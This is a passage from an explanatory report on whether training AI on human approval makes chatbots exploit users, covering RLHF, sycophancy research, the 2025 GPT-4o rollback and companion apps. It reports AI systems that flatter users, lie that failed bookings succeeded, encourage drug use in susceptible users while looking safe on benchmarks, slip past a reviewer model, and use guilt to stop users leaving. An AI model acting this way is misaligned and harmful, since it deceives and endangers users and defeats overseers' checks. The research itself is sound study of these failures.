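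The forum poster accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences, but doubts that current ones do. Changing people is hard, so any gain from it would probably be lost in noise, and it would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. An algorithm may also introduce someone to a channel because they will go on to watch its other videos. This gives them new information without changing what they want.

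Feeds can also make people angrier without any algorithm planning it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* notes that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. It argues that many problems blamed on algorithms alone come from a platform's design and its users' behaviour together. In this case the politicians, rather than the algorithm, learned that incivility gets attention, and an algorithm that optimised only for immediate engagement would have been enough for that to happen.

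## What do language models learn when they are trained on human approval?

Unlike a feed, which chooses among posts people have written, a language model writes its own text, so training can change every word a user reads. To build a chatbot, developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then train it on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing them. After that, they commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to raise a score based on people's approval.

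### How RLHF works

People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a number. They adjust the reward model until the gap between two answers' numbers predicts how often people prefer one to the other. In the usual formula, if the answers score r₁ and r₂, the share of people who prefer the first is

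1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 0.5 predicts that 62% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those people judged, so developers penalise the language model for answering very differently from how it did before this training. A number called β sets the strength of this penalty.

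For a given prompt, let p₀ be an answer's starting probability, p its probability after training and r its reward. Training aims for the highest possible average of r − β log(p/p₀). At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r − β log(p/p₀) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

p = p₀ × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

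Suppose someone asks about their business plan, and the model is equally likely to give either of two equally good answers. One also flatters the user, and the reward model scores it 0.5 higher for that. If β is 0.25, training makes the flattering answer exp(0.5/0.25), or 7.4, times as likely as the plain one, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%.

The raters had a much milder preference, since a lead of 0.5 means that only 62% of them chose flattery. With β at 1, the model would flatter 62% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, it would flatter 99% of the time. A slight bias that many raters share can therefore become something the model does almost every time.

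Flattery does no harm in this example because the answers are equally good. But researchers worry about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. RLHF can reduce sycophancy if people value accuracy enough. For example, if the plain answer above had earned 0.8 for being more accurate, flattery would have fallen to 23%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula, with β defined as the inverse, to work out when training increases sycophancy. The result depends heavily on how often the model gave the flattering answer before training. If it had done so only 1% of the time, the same bonus would have raised this to just 7%. A model that already assigns high probability to the right answer, whatever the user believes, has little sycophancy to amplify.

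They also show that a reward model can score corrections higher on average and still produce a sycophantic model. In an invented example, a user says something false, and before training the model corrects them half the time and agrees the other half. Every correction scores 0.5. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth is charming and scores 2, so agreeing answers average 0.2. With a strong penalty for departing from the original model (β = 2), training reduces agreement slightly, from 50% to 48%. With a weak penalty (β = 0.25), agreement rises to 98%, because the model now gives the charming answer almost every time.

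### Do raters prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the first thorough study of this question, tested five chatbots that their makers have since replaced. All five praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When users replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often apologised and switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

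To find out whether human ratings were responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, which Anthropic had collected for training. They used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favored truthful answers. As the researchers selected answers more strongly by the scores of a reward model used for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

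One problem with these results is that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) therefore grades both how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. It examines three sets of human comparisons, including the Anthropic one. The table compares the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected.

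| Source of the comparisons | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for agreement as weak, and note that it was often strongest when the user was right. But RLHF can greatly strengthen a weak preference. In the Anthropic pairs where one answer was more agreeable, people chose it 59% of the time. If a reward model learned exactly that preference and nothing else distinguished the answers, training with β at 0.25 would raise agreement from 50% to about 81%. Some of this agreement would be justified, but even if training mostly rewards agreement when users are right, the model may also agree when they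 are wrong.

The source of the ratings also makes a large difference. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 3.4 points among Anthropic's raters, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The groups saw different conversations and had different instructions, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the raters themselves.

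Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they don't notice the mistake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after ordinary RLHF. The training made the answers more convincing without making them more correct. On programming tasks, the trained models wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators designed. The programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

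### Manipulating only the people it works on

The model has no information about individual paid raters, so RLHF can teach it only what wins approval from raters in general. A company can instead train on feedback from its own users, such as clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. This feedback is free, and the chatbot may have a lot of information about the user who gives it.

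Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on user approval could lead to. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its messages from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They used four settings, with nearly 130,000 different opening situations in all.

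| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Lie that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Action advice | The user is unsure about doing something risky | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
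| Political questions | The question reveals the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The trained model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of a vital drug probably wouldn't make much difference.

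In these first tests, every user gave ratings that rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for the booking lie, which would fool almost anyone for a while, but most people with an addiction would not give a therapist a good rating for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users susceptible, and gave the model notes about each user's character. It learned to encourage harm among the susceptible users and still gave the others sensible advice. In one demonstration, a restaurant owner named Mateo asked for help with his temper. The model helped him look for the causes when the notes described him as open to feedback, but advised him to yell at his staff and family more often when they described him as believing everything the chatbot told him.

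An example with invented ratings shows why training favours targeting. Susceptible users rate a manipulative answer 10 out of 10 and other users rate it 3, while everyone rates an honest answer 7. The model therefore gets the highest ratings by manipulating only the susceptible users and answering everyone else honestly.

| Strategy | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate everyone | 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 3 | 3.14 |
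| Manipulate no one | 7 | 7.00 |
| Manipulate only susceptible users | 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 7 | 7.06 |

Training that keeps whatever raises the average rating will favour the third strategy, even though that strategy's advantage is only 0.06 points. A company watching its average rating would hardly notice the change, and 98% of its users would have nothing to report.

Targeting works only if the model can tell who is susceptible. With these ratings, manipulating a user raises the expected score if there is more than a 4/7 (57%) chance that they are susceptible. When only 2% of users are susceptible, a clue must be about 65 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance above 57%. The notes in the experiment were that clear, but models seldom get such explicit information about real users.

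When more users are susceptible, weaker clues are enough for a model to learn to target them. In follow-up experiments where half the users were susceptible, the researchers removed any mention of gullibility and gave susceptible users a liking for red and the others a liking for blue. The model learned to use the colours faster than it had learned to use the character notes. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It still learned to target susceptible users, but less precisely. About 75% of its conversations with them were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

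Williams and colleagues also let trained models reason in a hidden space before answering. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but much more of it simply justified whatever training had rewarded. This resembles the gym owner's belief that members like the convenience of a monthly fee. A company therefore can't count on finding a written plan to manipulate users.

### Removing the bad examples

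An outsider can easily see that a chatbot should not recommend heroin, even to a user who gives the advice a thumbs-up. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, review the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this, including one that gave the reviewer a list of principles and another that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently the best.

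In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but was worried about reading subtitles for several films. After the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. If the model had falsely claimed success, the user would probably have discovered at the door that the booking didn't exist, but they might never realise that the advice about subtitles hid a technical fault.

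The reviewer overlooked much of the subtler manipulation in the booking and advice settings. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones it let through.

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training helped even less. In the therapy setting, the model remained harmful even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity improved, so it looked safer than it was. Even without the safety examples, those tests often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they showed no difference.

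The experiment can't show how common this would be in practice, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful advice. In the advice setting, users who took the risk always had a good experience afterwards, which is unrealistic for someone who skips transplant medication. The experiment does show that a simple training method can teach a model to find users who reward harmful advice, if they exist, even when the model behaved well with almost everyone before training.

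### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Businesses other than chatbot makers can also train models on approval. A shop, for example, could have a model write advertisements and train it on the ones that sell. El and Zou (2025) simulated this kind of training in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, 20 simulated people chose between two versions, and the researchers trained the model on the version that most of them preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

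The trained models beat the originals in most comparisons, though rarely by much. The largest gain was in social media posts, where one trained model won 57.5% of the time. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for several kinds of bad behaviour. The table shows how often it found each one before training and after training with the second method.

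| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| False claims in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| False claims in news posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

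The models had instructions to stay truthful, but nine of the ten rates went up. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

The abstract makes the pattern look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. The 14.0% rise is an increase from about 23 to 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and two of the checks gave the same rate before and after training. The abstract's election figures also pair one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in false claims.

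The increase in false news posts from Qwen is more convincing because it was large and appeared again, though smaller, when El and Zou replaced the simulated audience with one described only by age, income and similar facts. Populism and product misrepresentation also rose with the new audience, but false campaign claims did not rise on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

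Simulated readers can't look up a death toll, so they don't penalize a model for inventing a detail that makes a post more vivid. Real readers sometimes check, which El and Zou acknowledge might limit the problem. Checking would protect shoppers less, because they often can't test a claim until the parcel arrives.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides flattering people, the updated model had endorsed their doubts,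 fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

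The RLHF formula shows how that can happen. For example, the main signal might score a flattering answer 0.3 below a plain one that was equally likely before RLHF, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.14 lower overall, and with β at 0.25 the model gives it 36% of the time. If the weight rises to 50%, the flattering answer scores 0.10 higher, and the model gives it 60% of the time, even though neither signal has changed and the thumbs signal may still be catching bad answers.

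The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results. It later called this "the wrong call". Amazon's pop-up advertisements had also passed their A/B tests.

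In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer just after reading it. Someone encouraged to quit their job may press the button immediately and regret quitting a month later, but the feedback won't include that regret. OpenAI reported in the same statement that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

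This is the clearest known case of user approval making a widely used chatbot worse, but it doesn't show how much of the change the approval data caused. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison without the thumbs data. It also said that the chatbot's memory of past conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

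### Does sycophancy come from approval at all?

A model could also learn sycophancy by imitation, before anyone rates its answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. It used three existing tests, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, how often it sides with a user who has described their beliefs, and how often it gives advice that comforts people, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise. The table shows averages across the three models, calculated for this report from the paper's separate results.

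| Test | After next-word training | After example conversations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flattering or evasive advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The example conversations affected the advice much more. The largest late increase came from a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check, such as solutions to mathematical problems, rather than from preference training. During that stage, one model went from siding with the user 82% of the time to 94%.

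Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences. That seems right for these three models, but training on human approval could still be a cause in others. The three models learned directly from fixed sets of compared answers, without a separate reward model, and unlike GPT-4o, none was trained on thumbs-up data from live users. Developers also often use existing chatbots to write the example conversations. If those chatbots had learned to please raters, a new model could learn the habit by copying them.

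The results fit the RLHF formula fairly well. Training multiplies the probabilities a model starts with, so a model that already takes the user's side 85% of the time has little room to get worse. If the reward model also rewards accuracy, this can roughly cancel out the effect of rewarding agreement.

Developers increasingly use a language model instead of people to judge answers, and this can introduce sycophancy too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values, such as empathy and social harmony, for 20 that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model with judges that emphasised or played down some of these values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judge emphasised a value than when it played the value down. The effect was modest, given that the researchers had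 selected values likely to increase sycophancy. Values picked at random sometimes raised sycophancy and sometimes lowered it.

### Are current models less sycophantic?

Companies report large improvements since the GPT-4o episode. On the benchmark site Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 14.5, the standard version of its successor, GPT-5, scored 5.2, and a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering scored 4. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

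Anthropic also found a slight increase in what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer could eliminate sycophancy by training a model to criticise everything, so a lower sycophancy score is an improvement only if the model still agrees with people who are right.

These improvements show that developers can make a model much less sycophantic while still training it on feedback. But each company uses its own test, so nobody can rank the models by comparing scores. Yang and colleagues found very high rates, but they tested much smaller models and deliberately pressured the models or described the user's opinions to them, so their results don't contradict these improvements.

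Current models still become more agreeable when they are given information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same messages with and without a short profile of the user. Placing the profile directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Tests without profiles will therefore miss some of the sycophancy that people encounter when a chatbot uses saved information about them.

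This doesn't necessarily mean the models were targeting anyone. Inappropriate agreement also rose when the researchers put a conversation with a different person before the message, but it fell slightly after long impersonal text. Personal conversation seems to make the models more agreeable, even when it contains no information about the user.

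## Do people prefer chatbots that flatter them or try to keep them talking?

Training on human approval makes chatbots flatter people only if people approve of flattery. Paid raters mildly prefer agreement, but they have little at stake in the answers they compare. Someone who has just quarrelled with their sister may want comfort much more than a rater does, or may want an honest opinion before calling her. Several research groups have now run experiments in which people brought their own problems to a chatbot.

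### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 models with human advisers. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that newspaper columnists or Reddit users had already answered. They added 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum decided they had. They also included 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature. The table shows how often people and models endorsed the user's actions, among answers that took a clear position.

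| Material | Human advisers | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the forum condemned | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts | No comparison | 47% |

The models affirmed users at a rate 49 percentage points higher than humans did, although the published paper words this as "49% more often than humans", which would normally mean 58% against 39%. A table in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint lists rates of 77% to 94% for the models on the advice requests, so they endorsed users more than twice as often as the human advisers did. Stanford University (2026) explains that the 49 combines the advice requests with the Reddit posts. The human rate on those posts was zero, so a percentage increase can't be calculated for them. The Decoder also reads the figure as percentage points.

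The gap depends partly on Cheng and colleagues' choice to leave out answers that took no clear position, which were about two-thirds of the human answers and an even larger share of most models'. If we count every answer to the advice requests, GPT-5 endorsed the user 39% of the time and people did so 12% of the time, while two small models did so about as rarely as people. The Reddit result is also weaker than it looks, because the forum had condemned all of these users, so a model picking verdicts at random would have sided with about half of them.

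Still, most of the models clearly approved of users more readily than human advisers did. All 11 date from 2025 or earlier, and companies report that their newer models are less sycophantic.

### What approval does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In one dilemma, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, although his brother's wife miscarried three weeks earlier. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated, on a seven-point scale, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were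 after approval than after disapproval.

| Rating | First imagined dilemma study | Second imagined dilemma study | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for people's own conflicts, presumably because they had already partly made up their minds. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dilemma. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one.

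People nevertheless preferred the approving replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source 6% to 9% more in the first and third experiments, and said they were more likely to come back with similar questions. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply. These people had a higher opinion of it, but it changed their judgement of the dilemma no more than it did for people who believed it came from an AI. People also seemed unaware of the flattery. In written comments, 7% of those who received approval described the AI as objective or unbiased, about the same share as those who received disapproval.

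The main weakness of these experiments is that they did not compare flattery with neutral replies. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They had chosen conflicts in which either side might have a point, so a person who had done little wrong but was assigned the critical chatbot would have spent eight rounds being told otherwise. Some of the difference in willingness to apologise may come from people who gave in to unfair criticism, and people would understandably rather return to the other chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral comparison, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

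### Flattery against neutrality

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, a neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the third questioned their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

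The people who chose the chatbot that agreed with them were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. So people do like agreement, even when the alternative isn't hostile. But almost half chose one of the other two chatbots. The choice also didn't include a chatbot that was both warm and honest. The researchers made the neutral chatbot by having a second model remove any validating language from its answers, so people who wanted sympathy could reliably get it only from the chatbot that also agreed with them.

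The agreeable chatbot had much weaker effects on judgement when compared with this neutral chatbot. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the agreeable chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that much of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the criticism in their comparison. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they had been, and someone can feel more justified without blaming the other person more.

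Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Those who received a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After each conversation, people with the agreeable chatbot felt better and more understood than people with the neutral one, but no more certain of their views. They became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. They also reported being slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent just as much time with other people.

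The difference of 0.19 points is small, and satisfaction was one of several secondary measures, so the difference could be partly due to chance. If it is real, it is probably because friends compare badly with a chatbot that always seems to understand. Nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade over a year.

### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

These experiments can't show directly whether flattery leaves people with false beliefs, because a quarrel rarely has a correct answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) used a puzzle that has one. People saw three numbers that followed a hidden rule and tried to work out the rule with a chatbot's help.

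In the classic version of this puzzle, the numbers are 2, 4 and 6 and the rule is that they increase. Most people first guess something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two. A helper who wants to please them might offer 8, 10 and 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. The helper hasn't said anything false, but the guessers become more confident and learn nothing, because only an example that broke their rule, such as 1, 2 and 3, could reveal the mistake.

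In the experiment, an ordinary chatbot with no instruction to flatter raised people's confidence and hindered their discovery of the rule about as much as a chatbot told to be sycophantic. People who saw unbiased examples found the rule about five times as often. This is good evidence that agreement can mislead people, but a number puzzle leaves out the reasons someone might reasonably want support from a chatbot.

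PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which Steve Rathje and colleagues had people discuss political subjects such as gun control with a chatbot that agreed or disagreed with them. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more, and their views became more extreme and more certain. They thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the one that disagreed was heavily biased. Agreement also made people rate themselves more favourably against the average person. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind over three weeks when they compared agreeable chatbots with neutral ones.

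Rathje and colleagues also found that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme, whereas validation made the conversations enjoyable. If so, a chatbot could be pleasant to talk to and still present the evidence against the user's opinion.

Obvious flattery can also put people off. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes a study by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang. When a very friendly chatbot adjusted its opinions to match the user's, people found it less genuine and trusted it less, but they trusted a less friendly chatbot more when it agreed with them. People seem to react badly to flattery they notice, so a company that relies on user ratings may end up with a chatbot whose flattery is harder to spot.

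### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Some apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner and earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or extra features. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user 200 times on each of six apps, each time exchanging four messages with the chatbot and then saying goodbye.

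On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were attempts to keep the user there. The companions made people feel guilty about leaving, hinted at something they would miss, ignored the goodbye or role-played holding them back. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, had no such replies. It offers wellbeing support and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose.

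The audit can't show why the companions replied this way. A company may have written the replies or trained its model to prolong conversations, or the model may have copied how clingy characters talk in fiction. On Character.ai, users create the characters themselves, and someone who chooses a jealous vampire may enjoy being told they can't leave. These replies are also possible only when a user says goodbye. In three other sets of chatbot conversations, users did so in only 12% to 23% of conversations, though more often in longer ones. If the audited apps were similar, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would include one of these replies.

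De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral reply or one of five replies taken from real apps, and people could then leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

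| Reply to the goodbye | Further time | Further messages | Wish to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
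| Begs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer. The abstract's figure of "up to 14×" can only refer to the number of messages, since the time increased about sixfold at most. The most effective reply kept people for 82 more seconds.

Many people stayed because they felt they had to be polite. One participant replied to Jessie's pleas with "You take care of yourself too". Some were angry and sent a few messages to tell Jessie off. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person said again that they wanted to leave.

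The hint about one more thing instead made people curious, and hardly anyone objected. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the hint were much more curious than those who received a neutral goodbye, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing. The hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not depend on a bond with the companion.

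A company that tested these replies by how long people stayed would keep all five. If it tested them by whether people came back, it would probably drop the replies that begged or grabbed. It might well keep the hint, since people who read it didn't want to quit any more than those who read the neutral reply. But these ratings are for a single line from an invented app, and people might tire of the hint after hearing it every evening for a month.

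### Can warmth be good for people?

Many people use companion apps because they are lonely, and the apps may help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a companion every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, so taking part in the study explains some of the improvement. But on most days, people who had just talked to the companion were significantly less lonely than the control group. De Freitas worked on this study as well as the research on manipulation, so he has reported both benefits and harms of these apps.

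Longer trials have found less benefit, but also less harm than critics fear. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games. After three weeks, the chats had made no significant difference overall to people's relationships or social health. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the agreeable chatbot was no better or worse for general emotional wellbeing than the other two.

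*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, in which 981 participants exchanged over 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day were lonelier at the end, depended on it more emotionally and socialised less with other people.

The researchers randomised whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and what kind of conversation they had. Participants chose how long to talk, so the trial does not show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Lonely people may simply have talked more. The randomised comparisons gave mixed results. For example, people assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier than people free to discuss anything, but tended to depend on the chatbot less.

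Three or four weeks is also short compared with a friendship, or with the years some people will spend talking to a chatbot. The effects could build up as people lose the habit of confiding in friends. They could also fade, since De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run.

### Is it an exploit or a taste?

The four tests that help separate an exploit from a taste give different answers for flattery and for the goodbye messages.

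People make mistakes about chatbots, but these mistakes don't always benefit the company. In the number puzzle, people were confident about rules they had got wrong, which is the same kind of error a bettor makes in expecting to break even. But participants in the loneliness study underestimated how much the companion would help them, and people who make that mistake will use a companion too little.

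What people say they want also differs from what they choose. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what support they would want for a personal problem, from either an AI or someone close to them. People cared much less about sympathy and praise from an AI than from someone close, and valued information about equally from both. Yet when other people tried three chatbots, most chose the one that made them feel understood. They may have given in to flattery, or they may not have known they would value sympathy from a machine until they received it.

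Offering people the chance to pay for a setting that makes their chatbot blunter would be more informative, but neither Cheng and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues did this. Most importantly, neither study told participants that the agreeable chatbot would side with everybody. Cheng and colleagues told some people that an AI had written the reply, but not that it would approve of whatever they had done. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants knew the three chatbots only by letters. If most people still chose the agreeable one after learning that it agreed with everybody, the preference would look much more like a taste than an error. Some people probably would still choose it, just as people ring a friend who they know will take their side.

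The begging and the grabbing come closer to the definition of an exploit. People stayed while saying that they wanted to leave, did not enjoy it, and thought worse of the app once they looked at the message. Their error was to show software a courtesy that makes sense only towards someone who can feel hurt. The hint about one more thing is harder to classify. People who read it recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but, like a $9.99 price tag, it did not drive them away.

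## How well does the record of gambling and social media predict what AI will learn?

The argument that AI trained on human approval will exploit people, much as casinos and feeds have, runs in four steps:

1. People make predictable errors.
2. Some of those errors raise the score that an optimizer works towards.
3. A strong enough search finds them.
4. Training on human feedback is such a search.

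If all four steps are true, training on human feedback will produce exploits. The record of gambling and social media supports the first two steps strongly, the third somewhat, and the fourth not at all.

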